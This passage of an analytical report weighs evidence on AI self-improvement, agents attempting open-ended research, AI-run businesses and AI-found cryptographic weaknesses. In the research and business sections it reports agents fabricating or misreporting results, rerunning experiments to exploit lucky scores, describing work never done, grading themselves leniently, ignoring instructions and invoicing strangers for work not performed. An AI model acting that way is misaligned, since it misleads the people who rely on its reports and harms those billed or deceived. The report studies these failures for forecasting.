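Neither that nor a faster launch schedule shows that DeepMind's models are improving faster than before. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs increasing research effort just to keep up its old pace. AI could provide much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in DeepMind's gains, without making progress any faster than before. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether AI is raising the pace or only maintaining it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are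 also getting harder to measure.

AI probably sped up research at Anthropic in 2026 by much more than many experts had expected. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The speed-up weakens the case for slow takeoff, but a doubling of research speed is still far from the pace that a fast takeoff requires.

### Lossy improvement or full automation?

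Nathan Lambert, writing before most of this evidence appeared, accepted that AI was already improving itself but called the process lossy. Lambert thinks three kinds of friction will use up the gains, so progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential. METR's doubling does not refute this view, because Lambert also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step.

One is that AI is best at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training a model lies in getting the final 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every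 day, and similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. Finally, leaders are unlikely to let AI decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark puts the chance that AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its account of self-improvement, so the two sources are not independent. Clark thinks AI research seldom needs brilliant new ideas. Mostly, people make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI has become very good at each step. For instance, by December 2025 an AI agent could reproduce published results from the original code and data in over 95% of cases on CORE-Bench, a test that Kapoor and Narayanan helped create, up from a best score of about 21% in September 2024.

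Both writers discuss PostTrainBench, a test close to the work they disagree about, in which an AI agent trains a small model to do better on a benchmark. By April 2026 the best agents had scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions of the same small models trained by expert teams. Clark is impressed that AI gets halfway. Lambert would point out that the second half is harder, and he expects companies to start training their models for the test, which will make the scores less meaningful.

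Anthropic's own experiments show a similar gap. Agents working on an AI safety problem recovered 97% of the possible improvement, against 23% for two researchers who spent about a week on it. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. For moments when the researcher had made a good decision, Claude did better only about 20% of the time.

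AI is good at running experiments but still worse than good researchers at choosing them. Lambert and Clark largely agree on this but differ over how much it matters. If choosing experiments takes 5% of the work, Amdahl's law implies that AI could still make research up to 20 times faster, which supports Clark's view. If it takes half of the work, AI could at most double the speed of research, and takeoff will probably be slow until AI learns to choose well. A Princeton-led experiment has tested AI agents on this more open-ended kind of research.

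### How much authority AI has been given

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that he had complete access to AI companies' records, and that they showed AI rapidly gaining authority in very broad areas. In this scenario, AI had reached the level of a team leader, made procurement decisions and moved significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this evidence would substantially change his views.

By late 2026 the companies had met part of this condition. At Anthropic, engineers often give Claude a goal and let it find the method, and Claude reviews other code before it enters the company's software. Google DeepMind may have gone further. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, AI agents control part of the computing power used to develop the laboratory's next models. This resembles the spending authority that Cotra described, because computing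 power is an AI company's most valuable resource. It matters a great deal whether the agents can decide what the chips are used for or only divide them among experiments that people have approved.

Most of the evidence suggests that people still hold the broader authority. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) says that people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. The public accounts from Anthropic and METR describe AI doing research and engineering, but do not mention it buying equipment or leading teams of people.

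AI companies have therefore given AI a lot of work but only limited authority. This falls short of what Cotra described, so Narayanan can consistently keep his view for now. But he should take the trend seriously, because in about a year and a half Anthropic went from delegating short snippets of code to delegating hours of independent work. METR's visit also gave outsiders a little of the access Cotra had asked Narayanan to imagine. Narayanan supports such transparency to make sure the rest of the world gets continuous warning.

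### A fast laboratory in a slow world

Even if automated research leads to a fast takeoff, its effects could still be slowed outside the laboratory. Anthropic and Clark both accept this, although they expect rapid progress inside it. Anthropic points out that even with greater intelligence, learning what a drug does over decades of use would take decades, and an election could not be held before the constitution allows it. For most people, it writes, "the felt pace of this future will still be set by the bottlenecks". Clark similarly expects Amdahl's law to apply to the whole economy, especially where digital work meets the physical world, as in drug trials.

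The same law applies to the earlier example of a sector that needs 20 years to absorb AI. AI could do 12 years of that work ten times faster, but the whole process became only 2.2 times faster. An AI company might automate 95% of its research while a hospital could automate only 60% of the work of adapting to AI, and RSI would then widen the gap between what AI can do and what hospitals do with it. Evidence about research speed, such as METR's, is little help in estimating the hospital's share.

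The 60% could rise, however. Anthropic expects robotics to follow soon after self-improving AI, and thinks greater intelligence might make clinical trials more productive. If AI could do 16 of the 20 years of work ten times faster, instead of 12, the hospital's delay would fall from 9.2 years to 5.6.

Cotra's scenario would also remove one source of gradual change, which is that AI ordinarily becomes useful in different sectors at different times. If companies hold back their AI until it can do nearly everything, it becomes available to every sector at once, and only differences in how long sectors take to adopt it can spread out the impact. If these lags varied as much as they do today, the impact would still be spread over many years. But institutions would have had less practice with intermediate systems, and the AI could do much more of the adapting for them, which tends to make the lags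 shorter and more alike.

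## A test of AI agents on open-ended research

AI can already run experiments faster than people, but for a fast takeoff it may also have to decide which experiments are worth running. Most tests of AI research leave out this judgment because they give an agent a number to improve and let a program check the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, tried to test this judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an AI agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

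The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's personality traits form a kind of space, so that researchers could measure and combine them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. Their predictions get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only if the difference harmed the predictions.

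Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and hand work to subagents. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for chips, open access to the web, and five days, which the team later extended to six. Each agent could check its remaining time and money at any moment and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The team fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no help with the research.

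### Good engineering, poor judgement

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected at least one agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but they rejected both papers.

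| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, objected most to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

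According to the logs, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, and it never looked for a seventh even though it had more than 100 hours left. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, and so risked discarding their best ideas early. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a researcher who drops every idea that fails it once will discard 70% of the good ones.

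The agents also made poor use of criticism. None of the reviews they ran on their own drafts recommended acceptance, and these reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected it again. They ignored instructions about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant rejection without a review.

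Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or distorted results to make a paper look better. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught this each time.

To see whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, the team repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset, which was a clear improvement, but it managed its money badly in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It too failed to make a new contribution.

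### How much can two papers show?

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, that the graders knew AI had written them, and that each grader had already answered the question in a particular way. The last of these may be a serious problem. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers and found that they favoured ideas resembling their own. The graders were also co-authors of the study. But the graders' main complaints, such as a sweeping conclusion drawn from a handful of failed attempts, don't depend on a preference for one approach.

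Some of the core team are known for doubting that RSI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they say this could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the results. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about why the agents failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, some blamed poor reasoning, and some thought the agents had become locked into an early belief. The disagreement matters for forecasts because software that makes an agent start again from scratch might fix lock-in but not a lack of creativity.

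Another weakness is that no person attempted the same task under the same limits. The original researchers had months, and a good researcher who was new to the question might also fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. The team answers that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number. That is a fair response to the concern that the agents had too little time, but we still don't know how far behind people they were.

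An outside expert thought the system had too few guardrails and that stricter software would fix some of the failures, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*. After its pilot runs, the team had asked Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 to improve the software, with limited success. It could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic restricts the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans further rounds with newer models.

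### Tests of newer models

Other groups have since run related tests. In one, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable's achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that lucky results would make their methods look better. Owen and Bye still describe progress as exceptionally fast, and think recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

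The largest test is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them linked to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions each had to meet. Nine agents then wrote a paper on each follow-up. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty, often because they described work that the agent had never done. The researchers read 64 of the logs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 and had failed to backtrack properly in 34. Two of the weaknesses in the Princeton study therefore also appear in other fields and with other models.

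Agents can improve a lot while still scoring zero, though. Opus 4.8 met 60% of the conditions about the research itself, while the newer Opus 5.5 met 80% and GPT-6 Astra 84%. Suppose a paper has to meet 20 conditions, and an agent has an independent 84% chance of meeting each. It will meet all 20 only 3% of the time. If the chance for each rises to 98%, it will succeed about two-thirds of the time. So without any sudden change in ability, agents could go from almost never producing an acceptable paper to usually producing one. The measured percentages are uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra did the grading, and Evans found that AI evaluators agree only weakly with experts.

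Companies are also working on some of these failures. Agents on long projects forget instructions partly because their software keeps compressing the record of earlier work into summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search the full record instead. Agents may also be getting better at using their budgets. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 481* that stronger agents reliably turned a larger budget into better results on a test called FrontierML, although those tasks gave the agents a score to aim for.

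### What the mathematical results add

AI also produced new results in mathematics in 2026. Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, lists an August paper by Stephen Chung, Wenyu Du and William Wesley, in which agents from different model families worked without a central coordinator. One of their results concerns the kissing problem, the problem of finding how many equal balls can touch a central one without overlapping, in 11 dimensions. The agents produced theorems and explanations as well as numbers. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of its Astra model had found new results on a list of problems. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a formal version of each argument.

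These results make it hard to maintain that AI can't be creative. They also don't seem to require enormous budgets. OpenAI estimates that finding its solutions would cost about $2,000 at customer prices for its Sol model, which is less than the agent behind either rejected paper was allowed to spend.

But these are not open-ended problems in the sense that Kirgis and colleagues mean. People had chosen the questions long ago and agreed exactly what would count as an answer, and a computer can check a formal proof. Easy checking makes a big difference. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, it has a 99% chance of finding one. If it instead writes 500 papers that people can judge only by careful study, and each has a 1% chance of being good, about five will be good. A reviewer who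 accepts 90% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones would pass 54, and only one in twelve of those would be good.

This is why better AI reviewers could matter as much as better AI researchers. The reviewers in the Princeton study consistently rejected bad papers, so companies might use such reviews to train agents. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

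The age of the models explains only part of the contrast with mathematics. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, yet none of the same model's 15 papers for Lee and colleagues met all the scientists' conditions. An AI can evidently be very good at one kind of research and unreliable at another.

Some results are harder to check than others, though. In Epoch AI's test, the agents failed even though they could measure every attempt, but each measurement took a lot of computing time and partly depended on luck. Results in biomedicine are even harder to check, because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*). AI research covers much of this range. It is much easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a new idea about personality in language models is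 worth a year's work.

Takeoff therefore depends partly on how much AI progress can come from checkable research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect rapid gains in narrow areas such as efficiency but don't think these will lead to broad RSI. They give little argument for this. The study can't settle it either, since Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. There are signs that checkable research covers a wide range of work. Torres also lists a Google system that designed a new way for models to use extra computing power when answering, which beat six leading models on a health benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents finish, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two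 to four hours.

People can also supply the missing judgement. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. If the same is true of AI research, a few people choosing questions for thousands of agents could still speed it up a great deal, until their time limited progress.

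### Why test takeoff if diffusion is enough?

The study defends slow takeoff, at least for now. Narayanan and Kapoor have said their forecast of gradual impact doesn't depend on slow takeoff, so a critic might suspect from this defence that they are more worried about recursive self-improvement than they admit.

The simplest reply is that researchers can investigate a question without making their thesis depend on the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan had wanted to run such a test for two years, and many other people's forecasts depend on the result. In a passage of their April 2025 essay quoted by oliviahelens, they write that the normal-technology frame is "about the relationship between technology and society". An agent writing a conference paper can't test that relationship. They discuss the study's implications only for the pace of AI progress, and do not present it as evidence that institutions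 will be slow.

Someone who thinks slow diffusion doesn't depend on slow takeoff still has a good reason to care about takeoff. In the earlier example, an abrupt impact required both slow takeoff and slow diffusion to fail. Suppose the study lowers someone's chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 20%, which is probably a bigger change than two papers justify. The risk of an abrupt impact then falls from 9% to 6% if the two are independent, and from 15% to 10% if slow diffusion has only a 50% chance in a fast takeoff. The risk falls by a third either way, so caring about takeoff doesn't imply that slow diffusion depends on it.

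In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to become more sceptical of their view after a breakthrough. If that advice is right, readers also shouldn't become more confident in slow diffusion because two agents wrote bad papers. If they do treat that failure as support, they can't dismiss a later success as irrelevant.

The study does bear on diffusion more directly, however. An AI that fits itself into a hospital would have to connect to old software, which is the sort of engineering the agents did well. It would also have to do several things the agents did badly: notice that a new procedure wasn't working, take the staff's criticism seriously, abandon the plan if necessary, and remember the hospital's rules a week later. As long as AI lacks these abilities, people will have to do much of the adapting, as the human-adaptation version of independence requires. But if AI companies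 train agents to do open-ended research well, that could both speed up takeoff and remove some of the friction that was supposed to hold back its effects.

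## Companies run by AI: competing with slow adopters

An entrepreneur could build a new organisation around AI and take an old one's customers, rather than fit AI into the old one. No hospital board or bank manager would have to change their mind, and the slowness of existing institutions would matter less as they lost business.

In February 2026, after a financial scare, commentators disagreed about how quickly AI would replace office workers. Fortune (2026) describes a viral essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI has displaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2% and American share prices have fallen 38%. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) answered that AI may improve itself without its use growing in the same way. In the past, adoption has followed an S-curve: slow while a technology is expensive, then fast,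 then slow again because the remaining adopters have less to gain. Citadel Securities also pointed out that daily use of AI at work had been stable. It argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, which would push up the price of computing, and that firms will keep workers who cost less than the computing needed to replace them.

The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour accepted all this, but asked what would happen if firms that use AI well became much more productive than the others. A large enough gap should drive the others out of business. Surveys might then find that few workers rely heavily on AI, even though those workers' firms have much of the market.

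A survey of workers, the kind of evidence Citadel Securities used, could largely miss old firms' loss of sales to new AI-based firms. Suppose the new firms make half of an industry's sales, with a tenth as many workers per sale as the old firms. They would then employ only one in eleven of the industry's workers.

However, the blog also mentions that very productive and very unproductive firms already coexist in many industries. This suggests that inefficient firms can survive competition for a long time, which is evidence against fast displacement.

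### Why new firms need capable AI

A new accounting firm whose AI drafts tax returns still needs accountants to check them, managers to assign the work, and procedures for when something goes wrong. The firm starts without old databases or habits, but it still has to build an organisation. If its AI could do nearly everything, the firm could do without most of that organisation and would have few people to retrain.

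AI's capability also determines how much cheaper the new firm can be. Suppose wages make up 60% of an established accounting firm's costs. If AI does a fifth of the work for almost nothing, a new firm's costs are 12% lower, and few clients will change accountants for that. If AI does nine tenths of the work, costs are 54% lower. Competition from new firms therefore leads to fast diffusion only as AI approaches the ability to run the business, and slow diffusion depends on capability more directly here than it does inside a hospital.

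A new firm run by AI still needs capital, suppliers, perhaps premises and a licence, and customers who trust it, which may take the longest. If new firms start with 1% of a market and double their share every year, they will have more than half of it in under six years. If their share grows by 20% a year instead, that will take more than 21 years. Better AI could speed up this growth by improving the product, but customers still have to be willing to switch.

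### Rivals with the same AI

In their debate, Cotra asked Narayanan about AI that could start and run a successful company on its own. Narayanan was not convinced that this is possible even in theory, because success in business requires an edge over rivals, and the rivals could use copies of the same AI.

Cotra agreed that the standard would keep rising, because an AI running a business would be competing with teams of people and AI. But she thought people could end up as CEOs only "on paper", because any firm that didn't let its AI make the decisions would lose to firms that did. Narayanan answered that we are definitely headed for that outcome. He compared it to the internet, which companies now can't do without. He expected the change to take decades, since jobs and companies keep shifting towards whatever AI can't yet do.

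Narayanan's point about rivals explains well who gains from AI, but it explains little about how fast AI spreads. If every accounting firm gets the same AI on the same day, none gains an edge, yet all may have to change at once. Waiting is riskier for any one firm when all its rivals can get the AI too.

The point also holds only if rivals use the AI they have access to. Narayanan's case for slow diffusion is that most organisations will take many years to do so. Until they do, a new firm that uses AI well has the edge over them that he says a shared AI can't provide. Slower adoption by established firms therefore leaves more room for new ones.

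Equal access to AI could slow the entry of new companies, though, because an investor may refuse to put $200 million into a factory if ten rivals with the same AI could open factories too and push prices down to cost. This matters little for an app that costs $1,000 to build. Shifts in jobs also affect how fast AI spreads, but only until AI learns new work faster than people do.

### Shops, a café and 15 start-ups

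AI has been running small businesses since 2025, so far with little commercial success. Anthropic's *Project Vend* began with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claude also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

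The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) went much better. With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, and it expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was to make the AI check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer, which Anthropic summed up as "bureaucracy matters". Other changes helped less. An AI manager meant to impose discipline approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

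Even a company run by AI therefore has to learn how to operate, and in this case people did much of the learning for it. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But a new firm can copy procedures that already work elsewhere, whereas an old one has to replace its procedures while it stays in business. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think people could run the office machine much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and it helps the machine that its customers work in the same building.

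Physical businesses run by AI have struggled. In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It later recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that by September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

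Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet, suppliers and permits for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, apparently because it forgot what it had already ordered. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of that went to setup costs. The police sent one of Mona's submissions back for revision (Willison, 2026).

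The café had not recovered by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. This resembles the limit Citadel Securities described, except that the cause was too few customers rather than a shortage of computing power.

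AI does far better when a simulation supplies the customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average. It can evidently manage stock and prices over a long period, but the simulation doesn't test whether it would find its own customers.

The most recent experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, tests this directly. Three leading models each thought up and launched five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

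| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Astra lost the least because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. It turned customers away because it took a rule about delivering within 24 hours too literally. Fable sold funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640. The increase would have offset most of its total loss of $1,013 if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

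Fable was therefore closer to breaking even than the headline suggests. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days, and the experiment included none for comparison. Still, none of these businesses came close to threatening an established firm.

### Are new firms winning yet?

Citadel Securities noted that applications to start a business in the United States were rising rapidly, as one would expect if AI made it cheaper to start one. But many applicants never hire anyone or sell much. Job advertisements for software engineers had also risen 11% in a year. If tiny firms were using AI to replace large software companies, demand for engineers would probably fall, unless the new firms were hiring them.

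Offsetting Behaviour describes one person using Claude to produce better charts than any that New Zealand's statistics agency had published. The anecdote shows that an individual can now do work that used to take an institution, but not that the institution lost anything. A statistics agency would keep its budget and legal powers even if everyone preferred someone else's charts.

Large American firms also used AI more than small ones in the survey by Bonney and colleagues, though the displacement story might suggest the opposite. However, most small firms are businesses like restaurants and builders, so the average is weak evidence about the few designed around AI. A better test would be the share of each industry's sales that goes to firms founded since AI agents became useful. Neither Citadel Securities nor Offsetting Behaviour gives that figure.

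### A software product and a hospital

Software should be among the easiest industries for new firms to enter. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a simple iPhone app for 24 hours, with a computer, a bank account and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It made several useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

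A second test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. They also earned nothing, and one of them sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done. The models used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else.

In software, then, AI can already do much of the building, and the main obstacle is now finding customers. Narayanan's argument about rivals is strongest here. If anyone can make a decent invoicing app in an afternoon, there will be thousands of them, and an established company with a known name and its customers' records may be safer than before. Finding customers would still be hard if every competitor had an AI that was also very good at sales, but together those competitors could make it very hard for a company without one to compete.

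A new hospital needs a building, equipment, licensed doctors and nurses, and contracts with insurers. In many American states it also needs a certificate that the area requires another hospital, and existing hospitals can object. Suppose launching a software product takes 12 months, and AI could do ten months of that work ten times faster. The launch would then take three months. If opening a hospital takes eight years, and AI could speed up only two of those years by the same factor, it would still take 6.2 years. The software company could also sell worldwide once it launched, rather than serving one town as the hospital would.

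New firms would therefore change some industries much sooner than others. In the lag model, wide differences between sectors keep the overall impact gradual. Displacement could be sudden for software workers even if it is gradual for the economy as a whole.

But a new firm could take over a hospital's work without becoming a hospital. It could handle billing, appointments and records, or sell patients advice that stops short of a diagnosis. The hospital would keep only the work that the law reserves for it. How much licensing protects slow adopters therefore depends on how much of their work requires a licence, and legislators can raise or lower that share.

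## Weaknesses in encryption: fast harm, slow defence

Tight budgets, old equipment and long approvals make a hospital slow to adopt AI, so it misses some of the benefits. The same obstacles delay the replacement of weak encryption, and that delay helps attackers because patients' records stay open to anyone who can break the encryption.

This became a practical problem on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Such cryptography relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. A weakness is a shortcut to the solution, though not always a practical one. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies explain that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. They do not name the algorithms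 and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The companies say that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Post-quantum methods are meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. NIST's standards rely on different mathematics, so they do not share these weaknesses. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum methods. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems sooner.

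AI seems to have improved quickly at finding cryptographic weaknesses. In late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. A little over four months later, the companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

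### How long the repair takes

The US government had responded three days before the companies' announcement. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades. Eight large technology companies backed the faster upgrade. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites a cryptographer who said that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

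British officials were calmer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its timetable, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

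Most official timetables allow years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives both Google's target and the date for new national security purchases.

| Who has to switch | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
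| British organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Most important systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

President Trump set the federal deadlines in June 2026, so agencies have about nine years to complete the move to post-quantum encryption. It took NIST until late October to publish guidance on which systems they should move first, according to Coker (2026) in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*.

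Ordinary software flaws are usually quicker to repair than weaknesses in encryption, because the supplier can send a corrected version. To replace an encryption method, an organisation first has to find everywhere it uses the old one, which may include door locks, medical devices and programs whose authors left long ago. It then has to update the systems that issue and check digital certificates, and make sure everyone it communicates with can use the new method too. Some equipment cannot be updated, so the organisation has to replace or isolate it. A security executive told Otto that infrastructure operators and other organisations short of money and staff will find this hardest.

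Switching faster is also risky. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed upgrade can knock out important systems, and fears a repeat of the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI cut their timetables from several years to about seven months once they knew of the weaknesses, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon set earlier dates for retiring the old methods. The speed of the switch therefore depends partly on how worried people are.

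### When discovery outpaces repair

If defenders learn of a weakness first, the time for which they are exposed is

exposure = repair time − head start,

or zero if the head start is longer. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption. If attackers need five years to find the same weakness, the hospital is safe. If they need six months, it is exposed for three and a half years. In this formula slow diffusion is simply a long repair time, so more of it means more harm.

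Even a completed repair doesn't protect information that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt when they can. If someone intercepted a medical record the day before the hospital switched to new encryption, the record may be at risk for the full 30 years it should stay secret.

A fast takeoff does not necessarily shorten the head start. That depends on how many months rivals are behind the leading company, and they could stay six months behind at any speed. But faster progress probably means more discoveries. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number of weaknesses awaiting repair:

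open weaknesses = weaknesses found per year × years to repair each.

An organisation that learns of four serious weaknesses a year and takes six months to repair each one has two unrepaired on average. If AI raises the number found to 40 a year and halves the repair time, the average rises to ten. To keep it at two, the organisation would have to repair each weakness ten times faster than it originally did. The earlier arithmetic about lags suggests that it can't do that if even a tenth of the original repair time goes to approvals, deliveries and other work that AI can't speed up.

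So for this kind of harm, the combination that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring, fast capability progress and slow adoption, may be the worst one, because unrepaired weaknesses accumulate. If capability and adoption were both slow, defenders would have few new weaknesses to deal with at a time, and if both were fast, they would have many but could repair them quickly.

### Attackers do not wait for institutions

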